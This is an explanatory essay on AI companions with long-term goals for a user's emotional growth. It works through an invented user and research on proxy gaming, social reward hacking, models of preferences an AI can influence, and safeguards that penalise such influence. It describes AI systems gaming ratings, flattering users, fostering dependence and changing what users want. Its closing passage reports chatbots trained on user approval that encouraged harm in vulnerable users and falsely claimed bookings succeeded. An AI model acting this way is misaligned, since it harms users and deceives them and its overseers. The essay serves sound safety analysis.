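# AI companions with a long-term goal for their user's emotional growth: risks, safeguards and tests

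## What a goal for someone's emotional growth is, and how it can go wrong

An AI companion is an AI system that maintains a personal relationship with its user, usually with memory of their past conversations. People use companions as friends, partners, confidants and coaches. People were becoming attached to chatbots long before large language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Today's companions run on large language models, which can hold long, open-ended conversations and adapt to a user's history. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

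Most companions respond to whatever the user brings up. Some now also have a goal for the user, such as becoming calmer, more confident or more mature. Emotional growth is a lasting change in how someone handles feelings and relationships, so a companion has to work towards it over months, whereas it can improve someone's mood in ten minutes. Somebody also has to decide what counts as growth, how to tell whether it has happened, and when the companion should stop.

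### A year with Ruth

Ruth, an invented user, is an accounts clerk who avoids the telephone and eats lunch alone. In January she asks a companion to help her become more confident with people over the coming year. Every Sunday she rates how confident and calm she feels on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer uses her answer to score the companion.

The agent now has a standing objective, a goal that it keeps across many conversations. Ruth's Sunday number is its reward, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. The number is a proxy for Ruth's confidence with people, which nobody can measure directly. When a system pushes hard to raise a proxy, the proxy tends to stop reflecting the aim. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that researchers trained on a boat-racing video game. It scored higher by crashing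 repeatedly into objects that awarded points than by finishing the race.

The horizon is the stretch of time over which the agent's results count. Suppose the agent could settle into any of three habits, with these (invented) effects on Ruth's ratings:

| Habit | Ruth's Sunday ratings | Total over 4 weeks | Total over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure her whenever she is anxious | 50 every week | 200 | 2,600 |
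| Have her practise phone calls and small talk | 38 for 6 weeks, then 60 | 152 | 2,988 |
| Talk her round to a life with fewer people in it | 48 for 10 weeks, then 75 | 192 | 3,630 |

Over four weeks, reassurance scores highest, because practice is unpleasant before it helps. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) regard this as a general fault of current training, which relies on immediate ratings and assumes that what users prefer in the moment will benefit them over time. They argue for longer horizons. Over a year, practice overtakes reassurance, but withdrawal scores higher than both, because Ruth feels calm once she has stopped meeting the people who made her nervous. A longer horizon therefore corrects the bias towards quick results, but Ruth's rating can still rise without her ability improving. The longer horizon also rewards slow projects, including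 changing Ruth herself.

### Where such a goal comes from

One source of such a goal is the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a developer collects conversations, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model so that behaviour that received higher rewards becomes more frequent. The resulting goal consists of habits that Ruth cannot look up, and the finished system need not contain any sentence about confidence. *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, Slingshot AI's 2025 launch announcement for a mental-health app, describes reinforcement learning on signals from the conversation, "both immediate and longer-term". The blog post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and rejects a more general proposal, in which users' reported satisfaction would tune the reward function itself. User feedback would be the top-level goal,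 with measurements of the world below it. Ruth's reported contentment would then determine how much weight a count of her phone calls received.

Written instructions can produce a similar agent without any training on Ruth. She or the company writes "help her become more confident with people this year" into the text that the model receives at the start of each conversation. The model also receives a memory of earlier sessions, which records what she fears, what she has tried and last Sunday's 52. The model, which its developer trained for general helpfulness, then works towards that goal as it interprets it. With this version, Ruth could at least read and amend the instructions, if the company shows them to her.

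The goal may also belong to the company rather than the agent. If staff repeatedly compare two versions of the companion and keep the one with the higher average rating, then after a year the remaining version may behave much as if they had trained it on the rating. Such a rating could come from survey answers like those published for Tolan, a companion app. Tolan's *Your friendly guide through life* reports a survey in which 86% of users said their Tolan had helped them get through an emotionally difficult experience, and 73% said it had helped them manage or improve a relationship. The company presents these answers as results and does not say that it uses them to choose between versions. A company that did so would be selecting for versions whose users say they have been helped.

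Slingshot's app, Ash, closely resembles Ruth's arrangement. The company describes it in the app store as "built for long-term growth", with memory, weekly insights, and a program towards goals that the user wants to reach. A release note mentions a Health Score that users fill in each week, but the company doesn't link that score to training in either the listing or the launch announcement. The company also states that 91% of users met or made progress on goals they had set themselves. That figure covers only people who talk to Ash at least a few times a week, so it leaves out anyone who tried it and stopped using it.

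Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, has made a broader promise. In May 2026, its chief executive announced an update with the "single goal" of helping users flourish in real life, through a companion that follows up on conversations and nudges people to contact those who matter to them (Klochko, 2026, *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*). Replika says it has more than 42 million users and that the 2026 version has a rebuilt memory. Klochko lists strong relationships, better health and meaning among the things the company wants for each person, but doesn't say how they would be measured, over what period or by whom. An earlier Masters of Scale profile of the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, *Replika is building your next friend*, credits her with a focus on human flourishing and, in the next line, with one of the largest datasets of conversations "that make people feel better".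 It is easier to collect data on whether people feel better than on whether they flourish, and proxies are usually adopted because they are easier to measure.

### Socioaffective alignment

Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to do what people intend or value. The conventional approach assumes that a person's goals are settled before she uses the system. Developers specify what the person wants, then check whether the system delivers it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a long relationship undermines both steps. Ruth's preferences define success (the reward function) and her perceptions supply the score (the reward signal), but months of conversation with a companion she is fond of can change either one. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting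 for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. This approach draws attention to conflicts within one person, such as those between what Ruth wants now and what she may want in December. Other researchers have modelled such changes in preferences mathematically.

Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure social reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean. In the social version, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that earns short-term reward but harms her long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, more disclosure or a better rating. Nobody has to intend this, and Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying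 when neither the system nor the user does. Their paper is an argument with illustrative cases, and they note that the problem has had little empirical study. Because their definition concerns short-term reward, it fits Ruth's reassuring companion better than the one that talks her into withdrawal, which is rewarded over the whole year. A companion with a growth goal can hack its reward over that longer period too.

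Kirk and colleagues describe what a user stands to lose in terms of the three needs in Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which they take from the psychologist Richard Ryan and his collaborators. Competence is the experience of mastering something, including the ability to change one's own behaviour and surroundings. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own. Relatedness is the experience of belonging and connection with others. Each need raises a dilemma for a companion: for competence, whether to please Ruth today or challenge her for her later benefit; for autonomy, how her choices can remain her own while the companion keeps influencing them; and for relatedness, how much time she can spend with it before it displaces other people. In each case, a companion can make Ruth feel that a need is met when it isn't. For example, praise after a bad meeting may restore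 her sense of mastery without improving her ability.

### Four routes of drift

The simplest way for the goal to go wrong is for the companion to raise the user's self-rating without improving the ability being rated. One Sunday Ruth writes that she froze when her manager asked her a question in front of the team. The companion replies that everybody freezes, that staying in the room took courage, and that she has come a long way since January. Then it asks for her rating. She enters 68, up from 55 the week before, when it hadn't praised her. Ruth does feel better, so she is rating herself honestly, but on Tuesday she will freeze again. A companion working on the ability would have had her rehearse answering the manager's question. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can increase a user's confidence in the human conversation that follows.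 They also cite research suggesting that AI flattery makes people less willing to see their own part in a conflict and repair the relationship, so the praise may harm Ruth in ways beyond the loss of a week's practice.

A companion can also close the gap between Ruth and her goal by changing what she wants. In March she mentions a choir that she would like to join but dreads. The companion answers that groups drain many thoughtful people, and asks whether she wants the choir or only thinks she ought to. The question is fair, but the companion asks it again in April, when a colleague invites her to dinner, and in June, before a cousin's wedding. By September Ruth writes that she never needed many people, and rates her week at 80. Kirk and colleagues count it as reward hacking when a system nudges users towards preferences that are easier to fulfil. A good therapist might have led Ruth to the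 same conclusion, since accepting oneself can be growth, but would have asked the question to find out what she wanted. The companion got into the habit of asking it because users who want less give higher ratings, and a reader could not tell the difference from the transcript alone.

The companion may become Ruth's only source of calm. Before a work dinner she panics and types that she is about to ring her sister. The companion suggests a breathing exercise first, since her sister tends to worry and make things worse. Four minutes later Ruth is calm, and the next time she panics she does not think of her sister. Something similar has happened to real users. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood them. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion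 said they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her.

Studies have measured modest effects in the same direction. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people who talked with an AI about personal topics showed, after 28 days, an 11.6% increase in their preference for AI as a source of emotional support and a 10.3% decrease in their preference for humans. People who kept to non-personal topics changed little. These are changes in stated preference, which are much less serious than losing touch with a sister. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed: some studies associate heavy companion use with loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find reduced loneliness or no measurable effect. How much social contact Ruth already has probably matters, and she eats lunch alone. Denton and colleagues report benefits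 for people who already have a moderate social network, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* warns of a vicious circle in which people with few contacts use companions intensely and then see others even less.

A companion can go wrong by deciding for its user what counts as growth, even if it never flatters her or games a metric. In October, Ruth's firm offers her a post leading a team of six. She declines because she likes her work and does not want to manage people. The companion records this in memory as avoidance. For weeks it returns to the subject, asks what she was afraid of, and proposes small steps towards accepting next time. Its training or instructions have led it to assume that a confident person leads. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a medical setting. An older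 person who misses a dose may have forgotten, been confused or deliberately refused, and each case calls for different support, but a reminder does not establish which it was. The paper proposes agents that track a person's state over time, within limits of consent and user control.

Commercial products already exercise some of this discretion. eMHIC's *Ash*, a summary of the launch material, reports the developers' claim that Ash forms a perspective on what a user should work on next. Klochko's promise that Replika will make people "just more yourself" does not avoid the problem, since someone must still judge whether Ruth is more herself if she declines the post or if she accepts it. Better measurement would not settle this, because what well-being consists of is in dispute.

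### How this differs from engagement-seeking

A companion that seeks engagement tries to keep people talking because the company wants their time in the app, or the subscription that follows from it. In all four routes of drift, by contrast, the agent's goal was Ruth's good, at least at the start, and the harm came from how the agent pursued it. This difference affects which remedies work. In slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI lists design features that discourage extensive use and encourage time off the app with other people. One slide compares two replies to a tired user who writes at three in the morning and wonders what else to talk about. A general-purpose chatbot offers a menu of topics, while Slingshot's companion, Ash, suggests some rest. The company chose the comparison, but the design does address engagement-seeking. It does much less about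 drift, because a companion could send Ruth to bed at eleven every night and still, in twenty minutes a day, persuade her to give up the choir.

The two faults can look alike from outside. If Ruth opens the app nine times a day, the company may have designed it to keep her using it, or the agent may have raised her ratings by becoming what she relies on to calm down. A cap on minutes would restrain the product in the first case. In the second, the cap would leave her feeling worse between sessions, and each session would then raise her ratings more.

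### Manipulation, dependence and ordinary influence

Changing what a person wants is not wrong in itself. People influence one another's growth all the time, and usually nobody minds. Suppose Ruth joins an evening drama class. The teacher tells her that she will perform alone in the sixth week, that she will hate it, and why it helps. Ruth can refuse. If she stays, the class may change her tastes as well as her skills, and by spring she may enjoy performing for an audience, which she would have avoided in January.

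Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement. The teacher's method still works when Ruth knows all about it. But if she learned that the companion praised her just before the Sunday rating to lift its score, she would discount the praise. A friend's pep talk before an interview is also a kind of flattery, but Ruth recognises it and knows its purpose. Kirk and colleagues would allow a companion to use rational persuasion, with sound arguments and relevant information, where the user has sought it. They concede that legitimate preference change remains hard to separate from undue influence in practice. Closeness adds to the difficulty, because people take advice more readily from those they feel attached to. A relationship with an AI also differs from a friendship because, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, it always involves a third party, the developer,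 whose goals may differ from the user's.

Dependence is reliance that persists or grows without matching benefit, or that the person would not endorse on reflection. Heavy use alone does not meet this definition. For example, someone who talks to a companion every night for years is not dependent in this sense if they sleep better for it and would endorse the habit on reflection. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it turns increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Behaviours relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and observable relational harm in 10.5%, so the behaviours are warning signs rather than proof of harm. The transcripts can show such signs better than they can show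 whether reliance lasts, because the median chat history among the 63 participants with usable timestamps spanned only a tenth of a day.

A teacher's work with Ruth also ends when the class finishes in June, and a good teacher is pleased when Ruth no longer needs her. Ruth's companion has no end date unless someone sets one, and if it were guided only by her ratings, it would have no reason to step back.

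Both definitions rest on endorsement, a person's considered approval of an influence on her. A growth goal makes endorsement harder to rely on, because a companion pursuing that goal can change what she approves of. If a companion talks Ruth out of wanting friends over the course of a year, she may thank it in December, even though she would have said no if asked in January.

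## A formal model of an agent that can change what its user wants

A developer who wants the companion to serve Ruth has to decide whether to go by her January opinion of its influence or her December one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the developer must make this choice explicitly, and compares eight ways of making it. In their analysis, each one either rewards influence that people may not want or risks leaving the agent with almost no permitted actions.

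### One person, several reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over the horizon. An MDP has one fixed reward function, so a developer who writes Ruth's January wishes into it assumes that she will always hold them.

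The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) drops that assumption by adding a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state. Her cognitive state includes anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates a step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

| Part of the model | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| States, s | What she can do and who is in her life |
| Actions, a | What the companion does in a given week |
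| Cognitive states, θ | Wanting more company, or wanting less |
| Transition function | How likely each action is to change her circumstances, her wants, or both |
| Reward functions, one for each θ | How Ruth would score any step if she were in that cognitive state |

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that take place while the person is in a different cognitive state. Ruth's reward function in January therefore also scores a December in which she is content and sees nobody. One could instead include θ in the state and keep a single reward function. But that model is most naturally read as scoring each step by what the person wants at the time, which assumes an answer to the disputed question without arguing for it.

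Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations at that moment. The inferred function also reflects tiredness, false beliefs and ordinary bias, and they doubt that anyone will find a way to separate a "true" reward function from these influences. They assume that the agent has complete information about the person's reward functions and how its actions move her between them. No real companion has this much information about its user, but the assumption makes their negative result stronger because the difficulty remains even with that information.

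If one policy scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach, the developer can use it. Otherwise the problem is called normatively ambiguous, and the developer must choose an objective, which is a rule for deciding which states' scores to add up.

### Bob, and judging each step as it comes

The real-time objective adds up the scores that the person gives at each step, as they then are. Writing the judging state after the semicolon, the total over a horizon of H steps is

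Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), for t = 0 to H − 1.

This seems to respect the user as they are at each moment. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to increase clicks come close to it, since each click comes from the user at that moment. Ruth's Sunday rating works the same way.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which Bob is judging:

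| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob rates the first exposure −100 because he is still in his natural state, but once converted he rates each later exposure +100. After two steps, the influencing policy has a total reward of 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. After three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The gap keeps widening after that, so for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

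A defender of the real-time objective could object that the scores were chosen to produce the problem. If Bob finds conversion so terrible, he should score it far below −100, and the incentive to convert him would disappear. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to restore the incentive, and the two would keep adjusting their scores without end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

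In another of the paper's examples, the person's selves agree about which action is better. In one cognitive state the person scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the other 25 and 20, so they prefer inaction by the same margin in both. But influence moves them into the state where they score everything higher, and over ten steps the best real-time policy earns 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. A companion could gain in the same way by making Ruth a more generous rater, even if every Sunday she would have preferred it to stop.

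### Charlie, and judging everything from the start

The obvious repair is to fix the judge. Under the initial objective, the person's starting state θ₀ scores every step:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), for t = 0 to H − 1.

A system can't raise this total by changing what the user wants, because the total is always based on the user's preferences in January. Developers would come close to using this total if they first learned a model of what a user wants and then trained an agent against that model over long simulated conversations.

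Charlie uses an imagined therapy chatbot built along these lines. When the developer learns his reward model, he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage them because its reward reflects what he endorsed then, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In the Bob example, if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and some accident restores his natural state, the best policy under the initial objective is to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Relearning the reward model every few months may not help, because a locked-in person will express the same preferences each time.

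Lock-in is a serious fault in a growth goal because people often come to value a change only after making it, and under the initial objective a companion has no reason to help with such changes.

Scoring every step by one fixed set of wants also doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the person's wants alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he led it. The initial objective favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would later score each step at −10. Ruth could likewise ask in January to become the most sociable person in the office and then dislike every week of it.

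### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons protect or harm users. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. An agent with a longer horizon can discover kinds of influence that take many steps to carry out. It also has more time to make up for any reward it loses at first by influencing the user, as with Bob. But it can also take into account harm that appears only later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

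All three effects show up in a worked example. The figures here are invented, and differ from those in the earlier table of Ruth's year. Suppose that her Sunday report would stay at 50 without a companion, and that the developer counts gains over that baseline:

| What the companion does | Ruth's weekly report | Total gain after 4 weeks | Total gain after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts her | 60 every week | +40 | +260 |
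| Urges her to practise | 45 for 8 weeks, then 70 | −20 | +320 |
| Persuades her to want a smaller life | 40 for 4 weeks, then 90 | −40 | +840 |

With practice, Ruth loses 5 points a week for eight weeks and then gains 20 a week for eighteen, a total of −40 + 360 = 320. With persuasion, she loses 10 points a week for four weeks and then gains 40 a week for twenty-two, a total of −40 + 880 = 840. The developer's reward therefore favours comfort over four weeks, but changing what she wants over half a year.

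With these numbers, practice doesn't lead at any intermediate horizon. Comfort leads up to week 6 and persuasion leads from week 7. Practice doesn't overtake comfort until after week 20, when persuasion is already 400 points ahead.

Different numbers would move the crossing points, but the final ranking depends only on the levels at which the reports settle. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and a change that the agent can't undo. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy under the real-time objective makes the change when the horizon is long enough. Here the reports settle at 90 under persuasion and 70 under practice. Practice would rank higher in the long run only if Ruth were more content with the skills she asked for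 than with a small life, and nothing guarantees that she would be.

Shortening the horizon is also harder than it sounds, because a system that chooses one item at a time can still have a long horizon if it picks each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results amounts to optimising the long-term measure directly. A company that selected each of the companion's replies by the predicted chance that Ruth would still subscribe in six months would in effect be using a six-month horizon.

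*Position* (2026) explains that as the horizon lengthens, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training falls back on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or emotional resonance. A developer who follows Denton and colleagues and sets a year-long aim may therefore still end up training on feedback from a single evening's conversation.

### Two simulations of comfort and company

In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (2026), Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated the choice between comfort and lasting improvement. The simulated person's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. The researchers trained some agents on engagement and others on long-term well-being. Those trained on engagement learned policies that gave immediate relief without improving the underlying loneliness. The researchers conclude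 that developers should train on well-being, or on an inferred reward, rather than on engagement.

The simulation shows that an optimiser will find the comforting policy when comfort brings a benefit now and harm later. It can't show that comfort harms real people, because the researchers wrote that harm into the simulation. They could train an agent directly on long-term well-being, whereas Ruth's developer has only her Sunday report. Even if that agent did better, this wouldn't settle the harder case, in which the agent improves the score by changing what the person wants.

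An earlier simulation, described in *Machine Love* (2023), shows how early tests can miss later harm. An agent moves around a grid whose cells can meet its needs, including a need for belonging. An evolutionary process redesigns the grid over many generations to maximise either the agent's engagement or its flourishing. When the process selected for flourishing, engagement rose as a by-product. When it selected for engagement, both rose for a while, then flourishing fell as the grid filled with cells that attracted the agent strongly but did little to meet its need.

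### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the real-time and initial objectives. Several of the others use an agent that does nothing as a baseline. They define influence as any departure from how the person's cognitive state would have developed if the agent had taken no action. This baseline is awkward for a companion, since leaving a distressed user without an answer also affects her, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it can be hard to determine in practice.

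| Objective | Whose judgement scores each step | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Often rewards turning the person into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so any influence that wins final approval pays |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the starting views, push the person away from them, or leave the person miserable |
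| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, provided that the agent leaves the natural course of their wants unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no weight on later steps | Still permits clickbait and flattery, and makes the agent less capable |
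| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that state, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | May allow nothing except inaction |

The final-reward objective is the most relevant to current chatbots, because developers commonly train them on people's comparisons of finished answers. People make these comparisons after the answers have already affected them, so an answer can win by flattering the judge or hiding something. In Bob's case, this objective favours conversion even with a single step, because only the converted Bob does the scoring. Researchers have since trained language models on user approval to test whether such influence appears in practice.

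ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as having the agent do nothing. The agent can't choose a qualifying policy if another one is rated higher in some state and lower in none. In the paper's example of success, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all of them think that staying stuck is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career.

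ParetoUD works less well for Ruth. She asked for help with phone calls, so Ruth in January would approve of practice, and a more confident Ruth in December presumably would too. But the companion could also produce a Ruth who wants a smaller life and might object to being pushed to make calls. ParetoUD lets every reachable version of a person veto a plan, including versions reachable only through manipulation. The companion might therefore have to drop the practice because a Ruth it should never create could veto it.

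Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies under all eight objectives in five small examples and marked each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Six objectives produced at least one policy marked undesirable, although the privileged objective did so only when the designer had picked a bad judge. The constrained objective and ParetoUD produced none, but their best policies were mostly to do nothing. The researchers made these judgments themselves and invite readers to disagree.

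Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one of these examples, though someone might still devise a ninth that doesn't. An objective that fails in one case can also work in another. The real-time objective fails badly for Bob, but it correctly avoids steering Derek into poetry. A developer with one narrow task could therefore pick an objective that suits it. A developer with an open-ended growth goal can't, because over a year the same objective has to work for Ruth's telephone, her family, the promotion she declined and whatever comes up next.

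A further example is a stronger objection to growth goals than the table. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energised, she approves of being nudged when tired. Many readers will think the trainer should nudge her. But her example has the same states, actions and scores as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Any formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will either have the AI convert Bob to the conspiracy theories or have the trainer not nudge Diana.

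The model therefore leaves out whatever makes Diana's case different from Bob's. Perhaps she signed up for the trainer knowing what it would do, and can cancel it tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model doesn't explicitly represent a person's wishes about how others may influence them. In January, for example, Ruth wanted the companion to push her on phone calls but not to talk her out of having friends. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes from the model that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changing preferences should count.

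### Penalising shifts in preference

Engineers have tried to limit the damage without settling that question. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users before it is deployed, and training it to avoid changes that nobody has reason to trust. The method penalises departures from a few "safe shifts" instead of trying to define a good change. One safe shift is for the user's preferences to stay as they were, and another is for them to develop as they would under a recommender that chose at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

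The agent's new reward scores each recommended item three times: by the user's current preferences, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. An item that appeals to the user only because the system changed their preferences now gets a much lower reward than before.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users became more predictable, and so more profitable, when their tastes moved into certain regions, which gave the recommender a motive to move them there. With a long horizon and no penalty, it drove them away from their original tastes and bunched them together. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty changed the long-horizon system's scores as follows:

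| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The summed score more than doubled, but the penalised system was trained to increase that sum. The improvement shows that training can keep a recommender close to the chosen safe shifts, but not whether those shifts are the right ones. Current engagement fell by about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

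Those figures assume full knowledge of how the users change. In a more realistic test, the researchers learned a model of the users from past choices and used it to train the recommender. The penalised system still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But under the learned model the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than twice its true score, so a company relying on such a model could badly underestimate the harm.

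Staying close to the user's existing tastes is a sensible default for a recommender. But a growth companion is meant to help someone change, and a penalty on every shift not listed as safe would apply to Ruth's new liking for company as well as to a new liking for solitude. The developer could list the first as safe, but would then be deciding which preferences Ruth ought to have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any such list will be incomplete and will penalise some harmless policies. They also don't want a system that actively works to keep people's preferences from changing.

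### Removing the incentive to work through the user

A different approach lets the user change but stops the agent from earning reward through that change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into robust parts, which the agent may use to earn reward, and "delicate" parts, which it may not. A part is delicate if it is easy to harm deliberately and a good reward for it is hard to write. The paper's leading example is a person's preferences.

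The agent's actions can raise its reward along several causal paths. A companion might raise Ruth's rating by teaching her to handle phone calls, or by changing what she hopes for. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the model, which here is what Ruth wants. To score an action, the developer works out how Ruth's wants would have developed under some default behaviour, then calculates the reward the action would have earned if she had those wants. Persuading her to settle for a smaller life no longer raises the agent's score, because the calculation leaves out the resulting change in her wants.

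In the paper's simplest demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Under the path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate part, the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent will use the short route. Similarly, a companion with no incentive to make Ruth withdraw would still adapt to her withdrawal if something else caused it, and could then make her comfortable with it.

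An agent trained this way can still influence its user by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated content recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive protects the user only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that it rarely comes to harm unless something is trying to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because people already hold them against pressure from many sides, but they have no way to prove stability in general. The assumption looks weaker for someone who confides in one companion every night, because that person has fewer competing influences.

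Experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step. The developer needs a simulation or further assumptions to estimate what Ruth would have wanted under the default, and any error in that estimate affects the reward.

Ruth's invented figures show what the method could achieve and where it fails. If the developer treats her wants as delicate, and Ruth in January would rate the smaller life at 30, persuasion scores 10 points below baseline for four weeks and 20 below for twenty-two, a total of −480. Practice still scores +320, more than comfort's +260, so the companion now has a reason to do what she asked.

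That result assumes that practice raises Ruth's reports only by improving her skills. Suppose they rise from 45 to 70 because she has come to enjoy talking to people. Enjoyment is part of what she wants, so the calculation holds it at its January level, and practice scores 45 every week. The total for practice falls to −130, and comfort again scores higher. To avoid this, the developer would have to let the companion raise its score by changing what Ruth enjoys, which is also how it raised its score when it talked her out of the choir.

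## A chatbot trained on user approval that singled out vulnerable users

Any reward that depends on a user's judgement gives an agent an incentive to influence that judgement. Training may never produce this influence, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the agent happens to try. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots to please simulated users played by language models. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users wanted it, a chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the rest.

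### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers usually pay annotators to rate a model's answers. Ratings from users cost nothing and reflect what customers like, so some companies train on those as well. Williams and colleagues imitated this practice with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. They used four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
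|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user with a problem such as gambling or anger describes a temptation or a relapse | To encourage the harmful wish |
| Advice | A user can't decide whether to try something risky | To play down the risks |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails | To claim that the booking went through |
| Politics | A user asks a question that hints at their own views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

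For the therapy setting, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 77,000 invented patients. Each had a name, a job, a problem, a short history and two character traits. The chatbot received these details as notes from earlier sessions, followed by a message from the patient. Training then went round the same loop many times:

1. The chatbot answers a large batch of patients, one reply each.
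2. A second model plays each patient and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
5. The updated chatbot starts again with patients it has not met before.

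The chatbot came to encourage harm without anyone instructing it to. Its replies varied at random, and some were slightly more indulgent than others. If patients rated those higher, the next version was a little more indulgent on average, and some of its randomly varied replies went further still.

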